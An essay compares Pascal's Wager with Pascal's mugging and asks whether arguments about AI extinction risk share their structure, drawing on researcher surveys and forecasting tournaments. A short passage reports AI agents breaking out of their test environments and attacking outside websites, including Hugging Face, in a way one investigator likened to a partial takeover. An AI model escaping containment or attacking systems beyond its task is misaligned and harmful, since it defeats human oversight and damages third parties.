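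Suppose again that the cost is 1 unit, and that you think a promise of 1 million units has a 1 in 2 million chance of being kept. The promise is worth half a unit, so you refuse. The mugger raises it to 100 million. If your probability falls in proportion, to 1 in 200 million, the new promise is also worth half a unit, and so is every larger one. But if your probability falls only tenfold, to 1 in 20 million, the new promise is worth 5 units and you should pay.

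No ordinary probability can offset an infinite prize in this way, but an infinitesimal one might. An infinitesimal probability is above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Hájek and Jackson discuss Sylvia Wenmackers's work on this possibility. If salvation is worth the infinite number ω and a sceptic gives it a probability of 1/ω, the product is 1, and he may not have to wager. Pascal ruled such probabilities out, and Wenmackers considers whether people could have them.

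### The comparison in full

| | Pascal's Wager | Pascal's mugging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the payoff | Infinite | Finite, with no upper limit |
| Part played by the probability | None, so long as it is above zero | Determines how much the mugger must promise |
| What supplies the payoff figure | Religious doctrine | The mugger |
| Whether rivals cancel | Yes, even if some are likelier than others | Only if they balance almost exactly |
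| What fails in the theory | Almost any act ties with wagering, and preferences are not continuous | The calculation gives advice that few people can accept, and may have no answer once it covers every hypothesis |
| Mixed strategies | As good as wagering outright | Worse than paying outright |
| A ceiling on utility | Contradicts the first premise | Limits what the mugger can offer |
| Ignoring small probabilities | Helps only people who think God extremely unlikely | Helps nearly everyone |
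| Objections to believing for gain | Apply | Do not apply |

Yudkowsky, in *Pascal's Mugging*, thought the many possible gods made the original Wager easy to answer, because infinite payoffs are all the same size. If two gods each reward only their own followers, believing in either has infinite expected utility, even if one god is a thousand times likelier than the other. Finite payoffs don't cancel so easily. Suppose that paying the mugger brings 10¹⁸ happy days with a probability of 1.02 in 10¹⁶, and that refusing brings the same reward with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁶. Paying is worth 102 expected days, minus the one day that the money in Pascal's wallet is worth, while refusing is worth 100. A 2% difference between two tiny probabilities is therefore enough to make Pascal pay, and with larger promises an even smaller difference would be enough. Likewise, in a Wager with repaired arithmetic,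 like that of Jackson and Rogers, it is better to believe in the likelier of two otherwise similar gods, however small the difference in probability.

Mixed strategies are a problem only for the Wager. In Bostrom's story, Pascal gains an expected 99 utils by handing over his wallet. Tossing a coin to decide is worth 49.5, and handing it over only if he wins a million-ticket lottery is worth about 0.0001. Going for a hamburger instead, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing his mind and paying later, is worth about 0.1. None of these is worth as much as paying outright. Hájek and Jackson remark that probability ought to matter even more when the stakes are infinite, because there is more to lose, but in the standard calculation it matters less.

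The mugging also satisfies the continuity condition, which the Wager violates because no chance of heaven is worth exactly as much as an ordinary good. A 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of the mugger's 10¹⁸ days is worth exactly one happy day, the same as the wallet. The mugger is therefore harder to accuse of misusing expected utility theory than Pascal is. The problem with infinity returns only if we sum expected utility over every possible hypothesis, as de Blanc's agent does. If every act then has infinite expected utility, they all tie again.

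### What a ceiling on utility does to each

A ceiling on utility stops the mugger from raising his offer indefinitely, and the victim can accept one without changing his other beliefs about probability or choice. A defender of the Wager can't accept a ceiling, because the first premise gives salvation infinite utility, but a critic can. Hájek and Jackson mention that Russell Hardin and James Joyce both insist that utility is bounded. Under a ceiling, wagering for God becomes an ordinary bet, worth taking at some probabilities and not at others. Some Christians already defend the Wager in that form. Michael Rota, for example, argues that you should wager on Christianity if you think it at least as likely as not. By the threshold formula, a probability above one half is enough even if the payoff is no larger than the cost.

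Hájek's finite version of the Wager, with a prize large enough to make the bet worthwhile for even the most doubtful person who gives God any chance, is harder to classify. Hájek starts with the probabilities and picks the payoff to suit them, as the mugger does. This avoids the problems with infinity, but the size of the prize now depends on what makes the argument work instead of on what Christians believe about heaven.

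Someone could also accept the Wager and refuse the mugger. They would have to think that there is a limit to how good any finite good can be, and that heaven is infinitely better than all of them. It is difficult to accept the mugger's offer and refuse the Wager if, as Beckstead and Thomas argue, a fanatic about finite goods must also pursue tiny chances of infinite ones.

Ignoring small probabilities also works less well against the Wager than against the mugging. Hájek and Jackson point out that many people think God's existence unlikely but not far-fetched, so the probability they give it would be too high for any sensible rule to round down to zero. Hardly anyone would give so high a probability to the mugger's claim to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension.

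Some objections to the wager concern what Pascal asks people to do. William James suggested that God might not give the infinite reward to people who believe for mercenary reasons, and W. K. Clifford argued that believing things on insufficient evidence harms society by encouraging credulity. Neither objection applies to the mugging, because the mugger wants only the wallet, and his victim can hand it over while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying.

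### Four questions for any other argument

In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky complained that people said "Pascal's Wager" as soon as anyone mentioned a large payoff, without checking whether the probability was small or whether there were equally large payoffs on the other side. One of his examples was cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, which he thought had a significant chance of working. The *Pascal's Mugging* page on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, contains a similar complaint about the newer label.

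Both complaints are fair, and the comparison above suggests a fuller check. These four questions are not a standard test from the literature, though Yudkowsky's complaint already contains the last two:

1. Does the verdict change when the probability changes?
2. Is the payoff independent of the probability?
3. Is the probability tiny?
4. Do equal payoffs lie on the other side?

An argument resembles the Wager if no positive probability, however small, would change its verdict. It resembles the mugging if a low enough probability would change the verdict for any fixed payoff, but someone can always choose a larger payoff to change it back. If the verdict depends on the probability and no one can choose the payoff in this way, the argument describes an ordinary bet, and we can ask whether the probability exceeds the threshold at which the verdict changes.

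A tiny probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a Pascalian argument. Someone who thinks God is as likely as not to exist gets the same infinite expected value as someone who thinks his existence almost impossible. But tiny probabilities deserve separate attention because some philosophers would ignore them altogether, and because they are often hard to estimate. In the bet with a payoff of 1,000,000, an estimate of 1 in 1,000 could be nearly a thousand times too high and the bet would still be worth taking, whereas an estimate of 1 in 500,000 could be only about two times too high.

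Whether a probability counts as tiny can also depend on the period over which one states it. The Effective Altruism Forum's page gives the example of a 1 in 100 risk per century, which is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. It seems best to consider the whole period that the decision affects, since otherwise anyone could make a serious risk look negligible by dividing it into short intervals.

The last question is how much betting raises your probability of getting the prize. If that probability is *p* when you bet and *q* when you refuse, *p* − *q* has to exceed the threshold for the bet to be worth taking. If *p* and *q* are equal, you should refuse, however large the prize. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *q* is nine-tenths of that, the difference is 1 in 10,000, about a hundred times the threshold in the million-unit bet.

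Hájek and Jackson describe a case from Kaczmarek that shows why it helps to ask all four questions. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of people, and she will release it if you give her your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. The chance of snow is tiny, but paying her seems more reasonable than paying the mugger. Hájek and Jackson ask why, and doubt that the right cut-off for small probabilities would explain it. The questions about the payoff suggest an answer. The medicine would save the same number of people however unlikely snow is, and the warlord can't produce more of it when you express doubt. Weather records are evidence of how likely snow is, and if they showed it to be unlikely enough, you should keep your wallet. There is also no reason to think she would release the medicine because you refused.

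## The critics' case that AI-risk arguments are Pascalian

Critics who call an AI-risk argument Pascalian may be making either of two complaints. The first is that the argument resembles the Wager, because it treats extinction as so bad that almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks acceptable, and nobody needs to ask how likely extinction is. The second is that it resembles the mugging, because campaigners ask people to give up money or careers for a minute chance of affecting a vast future, and the campaigners gain if people believe them. The first complaint predates public worry about AI; the philosopher Stephen Stich made it about genetic engineering in 1978.

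### A precedent from genetics

In the 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by combining DNA from different organisms. Scientists who met at Asilomar in California voted to continue a ban on the most worrying experiments. For other work, as Time's *Doomsday* recounts, they wanted strains of the bacterium *E. coli* so disabled that they would die almost instantly outside a test tube. Newspapers printed doomsday prophecies anyway, and some people wanted to stop the research altogether.

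Stich (1978), in *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, set out what he called the "doomsday scenario" argument for a total ban:

1. Even a low-risk experiment might produce a killer strain of bacteria against which humans have no natural defence.
2. Nobody can show that the probability of this is zero.
3. The result could be the end of our society or even our species, which is so bad that no research that might lead to it is worth the risk.

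Stich accepted the first two steps. The third assumes that we should prohibit anything that might cause such a catastrophe, and he pointed out that this rule would prohibit almost all scientific research. The next compound a chemist makes could be a carcinogen that nobody can contain. An experiment in artificial pollination could produce a weed that ruins the world's grain harvest ten years later.

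Stich wrote that Pascal had used a parallel argument, with hell as the catastrophe, and that the many-gods objection also applies to the doomsday argument. Abandoning the research could lead to a catastrophic famine if the climate changed and nobody knew how to alter crops quickly. A rule against risking catastrophe would then forbid banning the research as well as doing it.

He insisted that his opponent was real. Anthony Mazzocchi, a spokesman for a union of oil, chemical and atomic workers, had said that if the disaster had "even the smallest possibility of occurring, we must assume it will occur". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads this as giving the disaster a utility of minus infinity, which would rule out the research if the disaster had any probability above zero. Mazzocchi's words suggest a cruder rule that treats a small probability as a certainty. On either reading,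 evidence that the probability is small cannot change his verdict.

Stich took more seriously a weaker rule, that an activity should stop unless we have considerable assurance that the probability of disaster is very low. He thought it odd that this rule ignores the activity's benefits, but evidence can at least satisfy it. For an epidemic to start, a laboratory would have to create a dangerous bacterium, which would have to escape, survive in nature and compete with other microbes. Scientists could measure some of these chances. If the chance of escape were 1 in 1,000, and the chance of surviving after an escape were also 1 in 1,000, the probability of an epidemic would be at most 1 in a million, whatever the other two chances were. For the steps that they could not measure, Stich proposed using the highest estimate that a responsible scientist would give. If the benefits still outweighed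 the risks, the research could go ahead.

### When extinction outweighs every cost

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* applies the complaint about Pascal's Wager to AI without naming Pascal. It criticizes a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants the industry to slow the improvement of its most capable models. It objects that with extinction on one side of the calculation, "almost any cost on the other side becomes tolerable", although the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability.

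This can happen even if the loss is finite. Suppose a safety measure would do as much harm as 80,000 deaths. If extinction means the loss of the eight billion people now alive, the measure is worth it when it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 100,000. People could sensibly argue about whether it achieves that small reduction. If extinction also means the loss of 10⁵² future lives, Bostrom's figure, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10⁴⁷. No conceivable study could show whether a measure meets that threshold, so the probability no longer helps anyone decide.

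The commentary presents the Manhattan Project as an example to follow. In 1942 its scientists feared that an atomic explosion might start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not release energy faster than the atmosphere could dissipate it, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

Amodei could use the same example, since the physicists took a remote possibility of extinction seriously and did the calculation before they tested the bomb. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Amodei wants to slow AI development until work on safety and security can catch up, not stop it. He had also warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. That claim is about what AI systems will soon be able to do, and evidence could count against it. But Bethe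 had equations that could settle his question, and nobody has equations like that for AI.

Doctorow does use Pascal's name, but he was objecting to Bengio's broader call for precautions against possible harm from superhuman AI. Whether that call is Pascalian depends on what Bengio meant by "possible". If he meant any probability above zero, he was relying on the rule that Stich called hard to take seriously. If he meant a probability that nobody has shown to be low, he was relying on the weaker rule, which evidence can satisfy. Precautions also vary greatly in how burdensome they are, and a light one may be sensible at a probability that would not justify a ban.

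Sometimes the comparison is only a label. The technology site Techdirt filed Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) under "Pascal's-AI-wager", but the article describes AI agents that broke out of their test environments and attacked outside websites. Moody quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. She thought it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, partly because far more agents had taken part than she expected. She raised her estimate because of what the investigators found, whereas Pascal's argument does not depend on evidence of that kind.

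### A small chance of a vast future

The best-known comparison of AI-risk arguments to Pascal's mugging comes from the journalist Dylan Matthews. His Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) describes a 2015 conference for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Several people there told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with preventing an AI catastrophe. A later blog post, *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), reprints the reasoning he heard. According to that reasoning, even a very small chance of reducing AI risk beats fighting poverty, because an infinitesimal increase in the odds that 10⁵² future people exist saves more lives than poverty reduction ever could.

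Matthews tested this on a gift of $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that works on AI risk. He tried two guesses about how much the gift would lower the probability of extinction:

- 10⁻¹⁷ × 10⁵² = 10³⁵ lives saved
- 10⁻⁶⁵ × 10⁵² = 10⁻¹³ lives saved, or a ten-trillionth of one life

The donation is brilliant if the first guess is right and worthless if the second is. Matthews did not believe anyone understood the risks well enough to tell which guess was closer, and he called such probabilities "literally just made up".

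Matthews also imagined a wizard who says that humans will go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. Even if you think the wizard has only a 0.00000000000000001% chance of being right, by the same reasoning you should pay, because by Matthews's count you would save 10³² expected lives. He concluded that Pascal's mugging is a huge problem for anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction "to the exclusion of anything else". Someone who thinks that AI safety deserves some money, alongside malaria nets, could therefore agree with him.

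The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that nobody should ever use a number like 10⁻⁶⁶, which is how he read Matthews's second guess. He illustrated how small this is with a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado picks him up, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. The researcher has also just won the lottery for the second time in a row, and the presidential election has ended in a tie between Trump and Sanders. Alexander multiplied the chances of these events and got about 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who gives a donation a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of working must therefore think that ten times less likely than all of these events happening together.

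That is a good reason to reject Matthews's second guess, but it makes it harder to justify refusing the wizard. Alexander says you have to stretch your own credulity to find numbers for which Bostrom's argument fails. If no believable probability could make the donation a bad one, then the probability doesn't affect the decision, and giving the wizard $10 seems worthwhile too. A defender needs a reason other than the size of the future to treat the charity and the wizard differently.

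Alexander also denies that people worried about AI depend on this argument or use it very often. But Karnofsky (2016) recalls that most of the MIRI supporters he met relied mainly on the claim that "even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity", and for some time he thought Pascal's mugging was his main disagreement with them. Neither man had counted, and they may have known different people. Still, Karnofsky's recollection and Matthews's conversations at Google are together decent evidence that some supporters argued this way, as Mazzocchi did about DNA.

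In the philosophical dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger hands Pascal printed extracts from Bostrom and two other philosophers, Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, instead of inventing his own numbers as he did before. Pascal checks online that the extracts are genuine. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, and the mugger suggests an average population of one billion. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each.

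Unlike Pascal's mugger, an AI-risk advocate can't raise the offer whenever someone expresses a doubt, because the figures are already published. In that respect, the advocate's argument is more like an ordinary bet. But a large enough figure can outweigh almost any doubt from the start. If the donor in Matthews's first calculation decided that the charity was a trillion times less effective than he had thought, he would still expect to save 10²³ lives.

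Some recent arguments don't use these figures. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives one reason: if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, counting only people alive today. A reduction of one in a billion would save about eight lives in expectation, and one in a trillion would save less than a hundredth of a life. The conclusion depends on the probability, because the payoff is limited to people alive today and can't be increased to offset a smaller probability. A critic can still ask why anyone should believe that mathematicians could achieve a reduction of 0.1%, but Matthews's wizard example doesn't count against this argument.

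### Who gains from being believed

In Pascal's mugging, the mugger wants your wallet, which is a good reason to doubt his story. Matthews made a similar point about effective altruists, many of whom worked in technology. He thought the movement's causes increasingly reflected its members' class position and interests, and that computer scientists had convinced one another that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research.

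By 2026 critics were more likely to suspect the AI companies. When Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of rival companies agreed, the White House adviser David Sacks accused OpenAI and Anthropic of behaving as if the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". RT's *Trump rejects AI giants' warnings of existential threat* (2026) also quotes his advice that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks was attacking the proposal for a joint slowdown, but his advice ignores the obvious reason for one, which is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals.

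In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the scenarios "sci-fi" and says they appeal to AI companies because they help recruit a certain kind of employee. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz is more cautious, telling The Irish Times in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that for some people the warnings "might be a marketing strategy, at least in part". She also sees a bias in the opposite direction, since executives with fortunes and bunkers may think they are safer than they are. Most of the people who bear the risk, she adds, have no say in the decisions.

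Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists three reasons critics suspect AI companies of warning about AI risk for their own benefit. The companies may want to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get regulations that keep competitors out. He replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more.

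The survey is strong evidence against the claim that the companies made the worry up, but it is a weaker reply to Matthews, because academics who work on AI may also like to think that the fate of the world depends on their subject. Sincere people can also profit from regulation. A founder who has feared AI for twenty years may support a licensing law that would also ruin his competitors, and that would be a reason to examine the law whether or not his fears are justified.

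Even a well-founded suspicion of a company's motives often gives critics less reason to dismiss a risk than they want. Suppose you think a catastrophe has a 5% probability, and then a company warns you about it. If the company would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning isn't evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 5%. To lower it, you would need some other reason, such as a flaw in the argument. The mugger's motives matter so much because his word is almost the only evidence for his story.

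### The comparison with religion

Some critics compare the worry about AI to a religion. One part of this comparison concerns the structure of Roko's basilisk, an online thought experiment that The New Republic describes in a review of Robert Wright's book *The God Test*. In the 2010s someone using the name Roko suggested on the forum LessWrong that a future AI, otherwise benevolent, might torture for all eternity anyone who had failed to help create it. This is Pascal's Wager with a machine in place of God, and Diderot's reply about the imam works as well here as it did against Pascal, because a different AI might torture the people who did help.

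But the basilisk is an argument for building AI. Refuting it doesn't weaken the case for slowing AI down, and most people who make that case never appeal to eternal punishment.

Much of the rest of the critics' case is about tone. Dylan Evans wrote in 2015 that fear of superintelligent machines was "the smart person's Kool Aid", an allusion to the mass poisoning of a religious cult at Jonestown in 1978. Véliz's book *Prophecy* connects AI forecasts with ancient oracles. Such comparisons may explain why people are attracted to the idea of an AI apocalypse, but people can be drawn to a belief for bad reasons and still be right. In *The Great AI Swindle* (2015), Evans accepted that superintelligent machines might pose some danger but argued that other risks this century were more pressing and more probable, a substantive claim that had nothing to do with religion.

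The New Republic's reviewer also has an objection that doesn't depend on religious language. Wright thinks evolution has a direction and may lead to a godlike AI. The reviewer calls this "mostly hokum", because evolution doesn't necessarily favour complexity or intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker likewise objects to a premise, without relying on a comparison with Pascal. He denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine, in a passage that Alexander quotes and disputes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If he is right, an AI takeover is much less likely than many people fear.

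## The defenders' case and whether the probabilities can be trusted

Pinker's objection concerns how likely an AI takeover is, and most defenders think the argument should be about that. They reply to the comparison with Pascal that an argument is Pascalian when it relies on a tiny probability, however large the stakes, and they don't think the probability of an AI catastrophe is tiny. The strength of this reply depends on the estimates of that probability, which range from almost zero to 99%.

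### An ordinary probability

Yudkowsky had already given a general version of this reply in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. People kept missing the point, and in a later discussion he wrote three times in capital letters that low probabilities, not large payoffs, define Pascal's Wager.

This is too narrow as a definition, because the Wager also works at even odds. Yudkowsky gave better advice to his own side, saying that people worried about existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts. He reasoned that some ways of reducing the risk have at least a moderate chance of working, so nobody needs to spend money on long shots. He also said that if you let the probability be as tiny as you like, the state of the world no longer affects your conclusion. When Karnofsky said that many readers thought arguments like the mugger's were enough to recommend a charity,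 Yudkowsky asked who these people were. Matthews later met several people at Google who held this view.

Other people who take AI risk seriously also dislike calculations based on 10⁵² future lives. In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagined a US president who learns that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. If the president counted future lives as Bostrom does, he might conclude that he should destroy Germany. Häggström was uneasy about politicians taking such calculations literally.

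The philosopher Huw Price defended a more moderate principle in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. If the disaster is finite, that probability threshold stays above zero, as in any ordinary bet, so evidence can still show that a risk falls below it.

Ozy Brennan suggests in Thing of Things that people reason well enough about a probability of 1 in 100 and, with some practice, 1 in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at around 1 in a billion. When Brennan asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade, they gave numbers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody said 1 in a sextillion and then appealed to the septillions of people who might live in the future. If your library gives away ice cream one day a week and you have forgotten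 which day, you have about a 14% chance of finding some on any visit, and no one would call it Pascalian reasoning to go and check.

Brennan doesn't believe the 10%. People who study the evidence and conclude that AI will merely automate software engineering do something else, so those who work on AI safety are the ones it worried most. People who spend their time with others who expect doom may find a 50% chance moderate, and AI has so far done best at software, which is what AI researchers know best. Brennan's own guess is perhaps 1%, which is also an ordinary probability. About 1% of people in the United States are in prison or jail, and about 1% of people speak Korean as their first language. A 1% chance of losing the eight billion people now alive is an expected loss of 80 million, not counting future generations.

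Brennan also says that we should rush ahead only with technologies that we know for certain won't cause extinction. This is too strong because, as Stich had already pointed out, nobody can show this about any line of research. Brennan's comparison between technologies is more persuasive. Developers of malaria vaccines or sodium-ion batteries would be baffled if someone asked whether their product might kill everyone on Earth, but a good many AI researchers say that theirs might.

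This is a strong answer to anyone who compares AI safety with paying Matthews's wizard. It doesn't help someone who believes the risk is 10% but would give the same advice if it were 1 in a sextillion, because that person is still reasoning as Pascal did. Brennan doesn't reason this way, and calls people who argue from such tiny chances "very silly".

### What researchers and forecasters say

Katja Grace has led four large surveys of AI researchers and defends her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The latest survey's results came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, well before AI agents attacked outside companies. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania, reports that 1,489 people answered the question about extinction, giving a median probability of 10% and a mean of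 18%. This appears to be the survey Alexander cited against the charge of a corporate plot.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

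The question specifies no date and covers more than death. Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median answer on TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) as something like a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all". But a researcher could have answered 10% while thinking people were much more likely to lose control of their future than to die.

Wording strongly affects the answers in these surveys. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that two ways of asking about human-level AI produced medians more than 69 years apart. The researchers surveyed saw an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of machines that could take over every occupation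 only by 2116, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

People who agree to take part may also differ from those who don't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that machines would outperform humans. Grace thinks people underrate the survey because of misunderstandings, which she partly blames on her own terse account of the 2022 edition.

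Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its newest survey replied. Even if everyone who didn't reply thinks the risk is negligible, about one in twenty of all those contacted would still put it at 10% or more. That is the lowest share consistent with the survey, and it is far higher than one would expect from researchers asked the same about vaccines or batteries. People who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the question, so self-selection can have a large effect.

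A second source of figures is a standing panel of experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, who make forecasts every month. The panel has 339 members (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the survey round of 19 May to 10 June 2026, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

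| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. A catastrophe of this size could leave more than seven billion people alive, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that even the deaths of billions would not be extinction if some people survived. So the experts' figures for extinction should be lower than these, although humanity could also lose control of its future without mass deaths.

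The panel's superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, don't dismiss the dangers of AI. They gave a median probability of 70% that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

Extinction is where the two groups have parted most sharply. In late 2022 the institute held a tournament lasting several months in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call it the best exercise of its kind up to then. It produced these estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, meaning that fewer than 5,000 people would be left:

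| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. The institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the 0.12% given by the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. Many of their disagreements came from general views about how the world works rather than from anything specific about AI.

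Some individual estimates are higher. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave roughly 50% with no date, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg said 60–80%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, while a third group thought nobody knew enough to say.

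The figure of 10% turns up suspiciously often. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote on X that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade was above 10%. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade. It also reports that more than 270 experts give a 10% chance of a far milder outcome, in which AI causes over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody adds more safeguards. If both figures were right, a large share of the disasters that met the lower threshold would have to end in extinction.

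*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models were presumably trained on the published polls, so their 10% figure adds no evidence. Some of the agreement among people may also come from having read the polls.

### No frequencies, no theory, no track record

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that none of these numbers should guide policy. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for their evidence before worrying. A forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways, and they think all three fail for AI.

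One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases. Insurers predict a driver's chance of an accident from the accidents of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. None of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

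Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory, as scientists do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

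The only remaining basis for the probabilities is personal judgement. Participants in the 2022 tournament wrote down their reasons, which Narayanan and Kapoor found to be ordinary speculation. For example, participants suggested that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kill everyone by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

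A good track record on other questions is little reason to trust someone's estimate of the risk of extinction by AI. A record of calling elections correctly wouldn't make you believe a forecaster who announced an alien landing, and extinction by AI is about as different from elections as an alien landing is. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a very long record would hardly reveal a tendency to overestimate rare events.

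They imagine forecasters F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. So does G, except that he never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The logarithmic scoring rule scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Under that rule, you would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing F come out ahead. The sum goes roughly like this:

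- F and G differ on only 1 event in 100.
- On those events, F's expected advantage is at most about 0.01, so over all events it is about 0.0001.
- Luck gives the scores a variance of about 0.1, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts.
- Luck therefore hides the difference until that number approaches 1/0.0001², or 100 million.

Part of the difficulty is that F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would affect them equally, and by a similar calculation about a hundred thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart. Nobody will answer that many either. But G errs only on probabilities below 1%. A forecaster who never went below 10% could be caught after roughly a thousand shared questions. So the argument works against anyone who claims their track record shows they can tell a 1% risk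 from a 0.01% risk, but it is weaker against someone who habitually puts small risks at 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world. Forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk, and people in AI safety can signal commitment by giving a high estimate. The logarithmic scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is better off choosing a figure near the top of their range. Averaging many forecasts won't remove errors that most forecasters share.

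They mostly leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their numbers. That is a reasonable rule for governments, but it isn't evidence of whether the estimates are too high or too low.

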